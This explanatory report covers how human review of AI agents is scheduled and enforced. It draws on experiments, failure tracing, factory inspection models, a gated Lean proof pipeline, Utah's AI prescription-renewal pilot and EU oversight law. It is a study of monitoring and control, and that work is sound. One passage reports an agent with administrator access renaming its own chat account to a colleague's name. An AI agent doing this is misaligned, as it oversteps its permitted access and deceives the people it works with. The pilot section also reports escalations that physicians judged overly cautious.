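Luo and Ding tried six schedules on two kinds of task, each with ten stages. In the first, an agent wrote the related-work section, which reviews earlier research, for each of 40 machine-learning papers. It worked from the paper's title and abstract, one paragraph at a time. A second language model, which had the paper's real related-work section, played the human reviewer and told the agent what to change and how to continue. A judge model then scored the result from 1 to 10 for coverage and factual accuracy. Luo and Ding measured the reviewer's workload by how much of the draft it read, in tokens (word fragments).

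The second task was to build ten web pages, one section at a time. The reviewer looked at screenshots and had a document describing the intended design that the agent never saw. The judge scored how well the page matched that design and how clear its layout was. Here the cost was the sum of the stage numbers at which reviews took place.

| Reviews after stages | Literature reviews: quality | Tokens read | Web pages: quality | Reading cost |
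| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, which show how much each average could vary by chance.

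For the literature reviews, having the work checked mattered far more than when the checks took place. Three checks raised quality by about a point under all five schedules, whose scores were within 0.2 points of one another. Timing made a clearer difference to the web pages. Both schedules that bunched the checks together did badly, while checking after stages 1, 3 and 6 did well at a moderate cost. In one example, the page built with that schedule had the right title for a World Health Day campaign and the required news section, whereas the page built without checks had the wrong title and no news section.

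Late bunching cost the most in both tasks. Luo and Ding write that it also produced the worst of the reviewed web pages, but early bunching has the lower score in their table. The table is probably right, because only its numbers fit the cost weight at which they say early bunching becomes the best choice.

The experiments are a weak test of the principle. Only the late schedule has shrinking gaps, so a winner chosen at random from the five reviewed schedules would fit the principle four times out of five. For the literature reviews, the late schedule scored 0.01 points below the winner, so the case against it rests almost entirely on the amount of reading it required. But it was bound to require more reading, since a draft is longer after stage 7 than after stage 1. For the web pages, the winner's lead over the nearly even schedule (2, 5, 8) was 0.18 points, less than either standard error.

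Luo and Ding also show that their algorithm would choose each winning schedule for some values of κ and η. But they found these values after seeing the results, and the values fit the results rather poorly. The schedule that won for literature reviews is optimal only if a review removes about 70% to 90% of the error, and the one that won for web pages only if it removes a third or less. Yet reviews improved the web pages much more than the literature reviews. Scores on two different scales aren't strictly comparable, but the mismatch is a reason to give the fit little weight.

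A cleaner experiment would compare reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 with reviews after stages 3, 5 and 6. Both schedules have gaps of 1, 2 and 3 stages, in opposite order, and both leave four stages after the last review. The model predicts equal quality, with a reading load of 10 for the first schedule and 14 for the second. If the first schedule also produced better work, early feedback would have a benefit that the model leaves out.

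The results may also not apply to human reviewers. In each task, the same model was both reviewer and judge, so its feedback may have steered the agent towards work that this model rates highly. The reviewer also had a written target to compare the draft with, whereas a person often works out what they want while reading. Unlike a language model, people also get tired of rereading. The agent could rewrite anything after a review, so neither experiment covers tasks in which a step is final.

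### When errors begin

Evidence from failed runs supports early review more directly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run.

The median fault, 18% of the way through a run, would fall in stage 2 of a ten-stage task. With reviews after stages 1, 4 and 8, the first review would come just before the fault, and the reviewer couldn't catch it until after stage 4. An evenly spaced schedule starting at stage 2 or 3 would do slightly better. This is a rough guide, because the steps in these runs varied in size and half the faults came later than the median.

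Reading the draft at the right time may not be enough, either. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of these cases no agent acted on it. A human reviewer would do better to ask what evidence the agent has seen that doesn't fit its conclusion than to read only the conclusion.

Claude annotated the runs, with one instance reading each run in full. As a check, Wang and colleagues compared its annotations of 88 runs with human labels of the decisive mistake, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the start of the problem earlier than the human label in 37 of them. The start of the problem and the decisive mistake can be different steps, but the result depends on what counts as the start. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents make early mistakes and recover.

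### Inspectors on a production line

Factories faced a similar problem decades earlier. A product passes through a series of stages, each of which can introduce defects, and the manufacturer has to decide where to put inspectors. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the location of inspections and the share of items inspected vary. They showed that the cheapest plan is an "extreme-point solution". As Trippi (1968) explains in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, this means the factory inspects either every item or none at each possible inspection point. Lindsay and Bishop proved this for irreparable defects, and White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, proved it for repairable ones.

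This is because every item presents the same choice. If 3% of parts are defective, each inspection saves €0.10 on average, by the same calculation as for the invoices, so the factory should inspect the whole batch. At 2%, each inspection loses €0.10 on average, and the factory should inspect none. Inspecting half the batch is never better than both inspecting all of it and inspecting none.

This holds only if costs rise in proportion to the number of items and the factory knows its defect rate. A company that doesn't know its agent's error rate still needs to check a random sample, as with the invoices. Eppen and Hurst, in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974), found that when inspectors make mistakes, the best rule for a stage usually has one range of conditions in which to inspect and one in which not to, but that this pattern doesn't always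 hold. According to *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes* (Genta, Galetto and Franceschini, 2020), the first model to include both missed defects and wrongly rejected items didn't appear until 1973, and it described such a system without showing how to optimise it.

The factory models differ from Luo and Ding's 2026 model in a way that affects when to inspect. In Trippi's model, an inspector checks only for defects that could have arisen since the previous inspection, so a late inspection doesn't involve going over everything again. This removes the main reason for early reviews in Luo and Ding's model. But the factory has other reasons to inspect early. For example, if a part is already beyond repair, all further work on it is wasted. Work is wasted in the same way when an agent spends six stages developing a plan its user would have rejected.

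Trippi, building on a later model by White, treats the placement problem as finding the shortest route on a map. The planner works out the cost of every possible leg, the stretch from one inspection to the next, and a computer finds the cheapest series of legs from start to finish. The costs of the legs needn't follow a smooth formula, so this method can handle a pipeline in which one stage is much riskier than the others. Trippi also found that placing inspections somewhat badly didn't raise the total cost much, as in the calculation with ten stages and three reviews.

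### A check before a step that nobody can undo

Sometimes an inspection has to happen before a particular operation. Trippi gives the example of a product that is easy to test until the outer casing goes on and impossible to test afterwards. The rule in a glossary by the vendor Ventavid is to place a hold point, where work stops for an inspection, before any operation that hides the work or can't be reversed, such as painting a part or closing a weld. For an AI agent, such operations include making a payment, publishing a page and deleting a database that has no backup.

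The 2026 model has no such steps. It assumes a reviewer can revise everything the agent has done, and it gives errors at every stage the same weight. If stage 10 is a payment, the last useful review comes after stage 9, because a review after the payment can no longer help. At a cost ratio of 0.6, the model puts the last review after stage 8, so nobody checks stage 9 before the payment is made.

The best schedule with a review right before the payment is 2, 5 and 9. Its total of error and reading cost is 20.1, compared with 19.3 for the model's schedule, but it cuts the expected error in the payment from 2 units to 1. The later review is therefore worthwhile if an error in the payment does more than 1.8 times as much damage as an equal error elsewhere. Most payments would easily meet that condition. At a cost ratio above 6, the model's schedule would be much more dangerous, because all three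 reviews would be finished seven stages before the money left the account.

Luo and Ding acknowledge that a review at the end is appealing in practice because it gives the person a last chance to revise the finished work. But their algorithm never places a review there if a review leaves half the error or more, however little effort reading takes. That is reasonable for a report that the user can still edit next week.

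A rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming leads to the same answer by comparing costs. *Process Approach to Determining Quality Inspection Deployment* (Richter and McClellan, 2015), a report for the US agency that runs spy satellites, applies it to the manufacture of space hardware. Under the rule, a factory should keep inspecting unless the probability of a defect is below the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of fixing the defect later. Suppose an agent prepares a price list and sends it to customers. The list has a 3% chance of containing a wrong price, and a careful check costs €30. While the list is still a draft, correcting a price costs €5, so the check can't pay for itself. Once customers have the list, a wrong price costs €2,000. The check pays for itself if the chance of an error is above 30/2,000, or 1.5%, so at 3% it is worth doing just before the agent sends the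 list.

Richter and McClellan also mention older military guidance that put inspections as early as possible, before defects became very expensive to correct. The two pieces of advice are compatible. Frequent early checks limit the cost of corrections when it rises steadily from stage to stage. If the cost jumps at one step, a check belongs immediately before that step.

The step needn't be the last one. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have left the account renamed. A person reviewing only the final result would have learned about the change too late, but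 a permission check on changes to user accounts could have stopped it at any step.

Restoring an agent to an earlier version can also cause new harm. Wang and colleagues note that in current systems, a restored agent may repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, while 56 failed because of a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

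### Gates for machine-checked mathematics

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a pipeline with a gate at every stage. The pipeline translates the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large online reference work, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original formula. If an agent changes a sign or leaves out a condition, it can still produce a valid proof, but of the wrong theorem.

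| Stage | What the agents do | Condition for passing | If an equation doesn't pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extract | Write definitions and state each equation in Lean | The statement is in the library with its labels | An agent records why it is missing |
| Verify | Compare the statement with the source | The statement earns a "verified" stamp | It goes on a list for human review |
| Prove | Write the proof | The proof is complete and Lean accepts it | It goes on a list of unproved statements |

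Every equation has to pass or appear on a list with a reason, so an agent can't quietly skip the difficult ones.

Most checking comes before the proof, which saves the work of proving a mistranslated statement. One language model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another translates the Lean back into English without access to the programmer's comments, and a judge compares that translation with the source. Where possible, a program also puts numbers into the formula and tests whether both sides match.

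The software can check for contradictory assumptions only after the proof exists. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so the proof is valid but worthless. To detect this, the software replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the same proof still works. In one case, the source ordered certain numbers by absolute value, but the agent's version ordered them by real part, which contradicted its other assumptions. The language models accepted the statement and Lean accepted the proof, and only the later check found the mistake. The product with the casing, by contrast, had to be checked before a certain stage because the evidence disappeared afterward.

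Mei and Douglas compared the combined checks with a single language model, GPT-5.5, as the judge. These rates follow from their counts.

| Source of the statements | Miss rate, combined checks | Miss rate, GPT-5.5 alone | False alarm rate, combined checks | False alarm rate, GPT-5.5 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pipeline's own library | 1.7% | 9.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 2.8% | 9.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
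| Undergraduate problems | 6.9% | 12.7% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The first row probably overstates how well the combined checks work, because the numerical test or the check for empty proofs had originally found many of the errors in that set. The other two rows also show fewer missed errors but more false alarms.

An auditor agent goes through the lists first so that false alarms don't take up people's time. It corrects simple mistakes and prepares the harder cases for an expert. A corrected statement has to pass the checks again, and only a person can approve one that fails. Approving it can be right when the source itself has a misprint. The project found three misprints that the reference work's editors confirmed.

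In this project, automatic checks examine each statement at each stage, and people read what is left over instead of reading everything at three chosen points. With this arrangement, the project completed about a tenth of the reference work, roughly 1,000 entries, in two person-months.

The gates are less strict than they sound, though, because an equation can move to the next stage once an agent has listed it for human review. Of the library's 8,833 equations, 1,326 had been stated, 641 verified and 1,142 proved. At least 501 statements therefore had a complete proof but no confirmation that they matched the source. Someone who wants to use one of those theorems should compare it with the original formula first.

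## Prescription renewals in Utah: relaxing review as a record builds up

In a Utah pilot, an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions, and physicians are to review fewer of its decisions as it builds up a record. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research calls this earned autonomy, meaning that an agent gets more freedom as evidence of its reliability accumulates. In the mathematics pipeline, by contrast, every equation goes through the same checks, however well the agents handled the earlier ones.

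State and federal laws don't technically let an AI program handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements for the pilot, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of the pilot. Despite the title, the parties had signed it by October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including vitamin D, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners, but no controlled substances, such as opioids. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change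 a dose.

The patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with records of filled prescriptions from the Surescripts network. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects, as well as about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal, and the pharmacist can see that it came from an AI system.

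The system must pass the patient to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, or if the case is too complex or suggests a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their blood tests, blood pressure or hospital notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommends against requiring access to health records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, the office wants Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth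 appointment, and to note why they decline.

### The three phases

| Review by a physician | Doctronic, under the signed agreement | Nolla Health's later acne pilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every prescription, before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

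In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. From the second phase onwards, a physician can only correct a renewal after the system has sent it.

The office has since made Doctronic's first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the office uses those as its groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list advances.

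Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a review of a 10% sample of renewals, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase.

### Who is liable

Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, even in the later phases, when the physician may not see it before it goes out. The state licensing division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for authorising renewals with AI, or against physicians solely for being the named prescriber. Patients keep the right to sue, and the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves.

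In May 2026 the office objected that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Michelle Mello of Stanford still considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

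### Objections and early results

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of it only after launch, and argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is a good defence of the first phase but not of the later ones, which relax that review.

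The office has since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

Fierce Healthcare gives the results of the first five months as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows.

| System's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
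| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | The first wanted more information, but the second thought the renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Renew | Neither thought it appropriate on the information gathered | 22 |
| Escalate | The physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

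The physicians worked with Doctronic and judged each renewal from the information the system had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, both the system and the physician could miss the problem. The state has started an independent review, which will be more informative if its reviewers can consult the patients' full health records.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that someone might exploit by deliberately misusing the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

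Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. The original term ran until October 2026, and the office must decide on any extension.

### What 250 clean checks prove

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals in one medication group and find no errors. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>250</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

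*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/250</sup> ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

Dividing 3 by the number of checks that found no errors gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate. An error rate of 1.2% would still mean 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. Rare errors are even harder to rule out.

| Clean checks | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the checks would include an error that strikes once in 10,000 renewals |
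| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

These bounds assume that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean record of 250 renewals is compatible with an error rate of about 2.4%.

Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 125 patients each renew two drugs in the same group, and an undisclosed illness would make both renewals wrong, the 250 renewals provide only 125 independent checks. The bound is then about 2.4%, even if the physicians miss nothing.

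The mix of drugs within a group also matters. The agreement puts aspirin in the same group as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. A record made up mostly of aspirin renewals would provide little evidence of whether the system handles apixaban safely.

### Why sampling has to continue

After the first two phases, physicians keep adding to the record by reviewing a random sample of renewals. If the system handles 10,000 renewals a month and physicians check 10% of them, they need 30 months to reach 30,000 checks. At 5% they need five years, but Utah can authorise a pilot for only three.

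Sampling detects a large change much sooner. Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 0.1% to 2%. Physicians who catch every error in their sample would then find about 20 a month instead of one. But by the end of the first month, the system would have sent about 200 wrong renewals, 180 of them outside the sample. The company would have to search its records for similar cases and contact those patients.

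A random sample is also a poor way to find rare but serious errors. If one occurs each month, a 10% sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including it. Complaints, pharmacists' referrals and hospital admissions can reveal cases that the sample misses, so physicians should investigate these as well as the sample. The agreement already provides for a quarterly analysis of escalated cases.

### When the system or its patients change

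A clean record applies to a particular version of the system and the particular group of patients who used it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals, since physicians thought many escalations were too cautious.

In the 1,000 requests above, the system escalated 87 that it could have approved and 193 that it was right to escalate. Suppose a new version approves 80 of the 87 and 10 of the 193. Those 10 errors would be only 1.2% of all its approvals, so they might not stand out in a sample. But they would be 11% of the 90 renewals that only the new version approves. Even a long record of the old version's approvals would contain no cases like these 90, because the old version escalated them.

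The agreement provides for regular updates but doesn't restart the count of reviewed renewals after each update. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after its adoption without the same scrutiny. One way to limit this would be to run each new version on stored cases and have physicians examine every case where it disagrees with the previous version. Doctronic already has to log the system's decisions. The test wouldn't show how patients respond to new questions, so a major update would still need some prior review of live cases.

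New patients can make the record less informative even if the software stays the same. Suppose only 12 of the 250 checked renewals were for people over 75. Finding no errors in those 12 would be compatible with an error rate as high as 22% in that age group. If a partnership with a retirement home then brought in hundreds of older patients, the overall bound of 1.2% would be a poor guide to their safety. The office acknowledges it doesn't know how people who chose to use the pilot differ from other patients.

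Evidence from a different task is even weaker. Before launch, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal often depends on how a patient's condition has changed over months.

### Should a track record replace prior review?

The case for relaxing review depends partly on what happens without the pilot. The office argues that physicians often work through queues of refill requests with little attention to each one, and that Utah pharmacists can dispense some emergency refills without a prescriber's authorisation. It also cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 US deaths a year. If physicians have to approve every AI renewal forever, patients may wait longer and physicians will save less time.

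The comparison has limits, which the office partly concedes. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person. The estimate of deaths also covers every reason for not taking medication, including cost, so faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths.

The American College of Physicians (2026) opposes autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe. It argues that an evaluation should look for clinically significant problems the system missed, as well as measuring its agreement with physicians. It adds that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The organisation also warns of automation bias. If physicians trust the system too readily, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is safe, but their review before renewal also protects patients less.

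The decision to relax review should depend on the drug as well as the number of clean checks. Suppose each check costs $5. After 250 clean checks, the next one probably has at most a 1.2% chance of catching an error, so it is worthwhile only if catching an error would save more than about $400. An unnecessary renewal of vitamin D will usually do less harm than that. But if a wrongly renewed blood thinner caused $50,000 of harm, checking would be worthwhile until it caught fewer than one error in 10,000 renewals. Showing that the rate was that low would take about 30,000 clean checks of that drug.

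In Doctronic's actual record, 3% of recommended renewals satisfied neither physician. If those were real errors, a $5 check would pay for itself whenever catching one saved more than about $170. That supports keeping prior review for most of the list, at least until the independent reviewers have determined how serious those cases were.

In its May memorandum, the office proposed closer supervision of riskier drugs. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the system would ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and would refer the patient to a physician if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last 30 days. The patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days, then have a physician's review twice a year. These rules would continue no matter how many renewals the system had completed without problems.

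Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems start treatment as well as renew it, have clearer requirements for relaxing review. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews in Nolla's acne pilot. For these pilots, the office requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy that rule out automatic treatment.

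Whether a company passes can depend on how it counts agreement with physicians. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if only the first physician's opinion counted, but pass if either physician's approval was enough. Doctronic's own written agreement lists the measures to track but doesn't set a passing score for any of them. The hard-stop rule is a useful addition because a missed pregnancy lowers the agreement rate no more than a dispute over a routine blood test does.

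The AI in these newer pilots can also lose autonomy. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

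## European law: which decisions need a human overseer

Utah's officials agree on the amount of human review with each company separately. The European Union instead sets general rules in two laws, and a company can comply with one and still break the other. The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems in "high-risk" uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone.

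The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect. An agent that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan is high-risk. An agent that only processes suppliers' invoices usually isn't, so the Act's oversight rules would let the company buying the forty chairs automate the whole purchase.

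### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly about design. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
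- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so monitoring could be enough for one system while another needs approval. The article also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or require anyone to test the overseers. A regulator could still argue that oversight isn't "effective" without evidence that it works.

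The stop requirement is more concrete, but harder to apply to an agent than to a factory machine. If someone halts a hiring agent after it has sent 60 of 150 rejection emails, it isn't obvious what a safe state would be.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to provide human overseers with competence, training, authority and support. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also inform people when a system in one of the listed high-risk uses makes or helps make decisions about them.

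The requirement that overseers have authority would have mattered in the Polish job centres, where advisers' power to override the algorithm was mostly formal. The law is less clear about workload, because Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. If a company gave one recruiter 400 cases in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each, and lawyers could argue about whether she had the "necessary support".

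These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them but didn't change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For some of those products, the Commission can limit the oversight rules where the other law protects people at least as well. Until December 2027, the GDPR matters more for hiring and loans because it already applies.

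### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 requires human review at a particular stage in one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm only 4%, but if the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 20%. The rule's benefit therefore depends on the two people checking "separately", much as it does in double reading of mammograms. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each person wrongly rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject almost 10%. That is a reasonable trade when acting on a false match means detaining the wrong person.

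But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

Article 26 also requires police to get authorisation when they use such a system on recorded material to search for a particular suspect. The authorisation must come from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding, beforehand or within 48 hours. The initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts is exempt. The authorisation settles only whether the search may happen, so it can't catch a wrong match. Protection against wrong matches depends on another rule in the article, which forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because of the system's output.

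### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under a narrow reading, a company could easily avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that much harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.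 It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, producing it is already an automated decision.

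The Court was mainly worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain a formula that usually only SCHUFA had, and SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to explain it. OQ could have asked both companies without learning why she had been refused.

Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

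Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The outcome might therefore differ for a lender that often departs from the scores. The ruling doesn't give a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

### What a signature at the end is worth

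Suppose a bank's own agent assesses 1,000 loan applications and recommends refusing 300. A loan officer signs every letter and overturns 3 of the 300 recommendations. On the Court's reasoning, the agent's recommendation looks like the real decision, and the officer's signature doesn't take it outside Article 22.

That is probably right, but the ruling doesn't fully settle it. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas here the bank both holds the formula and makes the final decision, so it can explain the refusal itself. A court might instead ask whether the officer's role is real enough that the decision no longer rests "solely" on automation.

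The number of refusals the officer overturns is an unreliable sign of whether she really reviews them. As with permission prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is reading. A court that looked only at how often the outcome follows the score couldn't distinguish a careful officer who usually agrees with it from a colleague who signs without reading. The bank could produce better evidence by having the officer decide a random sample of cases before she sees the recommendation. It could also record which facts led her to overturn a refusal.

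The ruling doesn't require the bank to put a person at the end of the pipeline, either. The bank can accept that the decision is automated, rely on one of the exceptions and offer a human review to applicants who ask for one. Cases are then escalated by the applicant's request instead of a confidence score. Applicants are well placed to do this when, for example, the agent has misread their income of €3,200 as €2,300, because they know the right figure. But many people won't complain. If 15 of the 300 refusals are wrong and one in five of those applicants contests, the reviewer sees only 3 of the 15.

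### A hiring pipeline, stage by stage

Suppose 200 people apply for a job. An agent drops 150 of them for not meeting the requirements, ranks the other 50 and interviews the top 10 by chat. A manager then meets three and hires one, and the agent emails the rest.

From December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 will cover this system as a whole, but they don't specify where in the pipeline the human overseer should be. Whether Article 22 applies depends on what happened to each applicant.

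| Stage | What a person looks at | Likely position under Article 22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screen the CVs | None of the 150 that the agent drops | An automated decision about each of the 150 |
| Rank the rest | The top 10 | An automated decision about the 40 below them |
| Interview by chat | The agent's summaries of 10 interviews | Unclear: depends how strongly the manager relies on the summaries |
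| Choose | Three candidates in person | A human decision about those three |
| Send the emails | Nothing | No new decision, unless the agent changes who gets which email |

The manager makes a real choice, but only after the agent has turned away 190 people. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 covers, so the readings in the first two rows are fairly safe. Employers will have the most to argue about in the third row.

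Reading all 150 dropped applications at two minutes each would take a recruiter five hours, while reading a random 30 would take one. If the agent had wrongly dropped 8 people, the sample would include at least one of them about 84% of the time, so sampling is a quick way to detect faulty screening. But if the sample happens to look fine, the other 120 applicants get no human review. Article 22 protects each applicant, and a human check on someone else's application isn't human involvement in theirs. Random samples suit invoices because the company bears the average loss, whereas an applicant who loses a job through an error bears that whole loss, however low the average is.

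The employer could also try the exception for contracts, by arguing that it cannot hire anyone without automated screening. That would be hard to defend with 200 applications that take five hours to read, but more plausible with 20,000.

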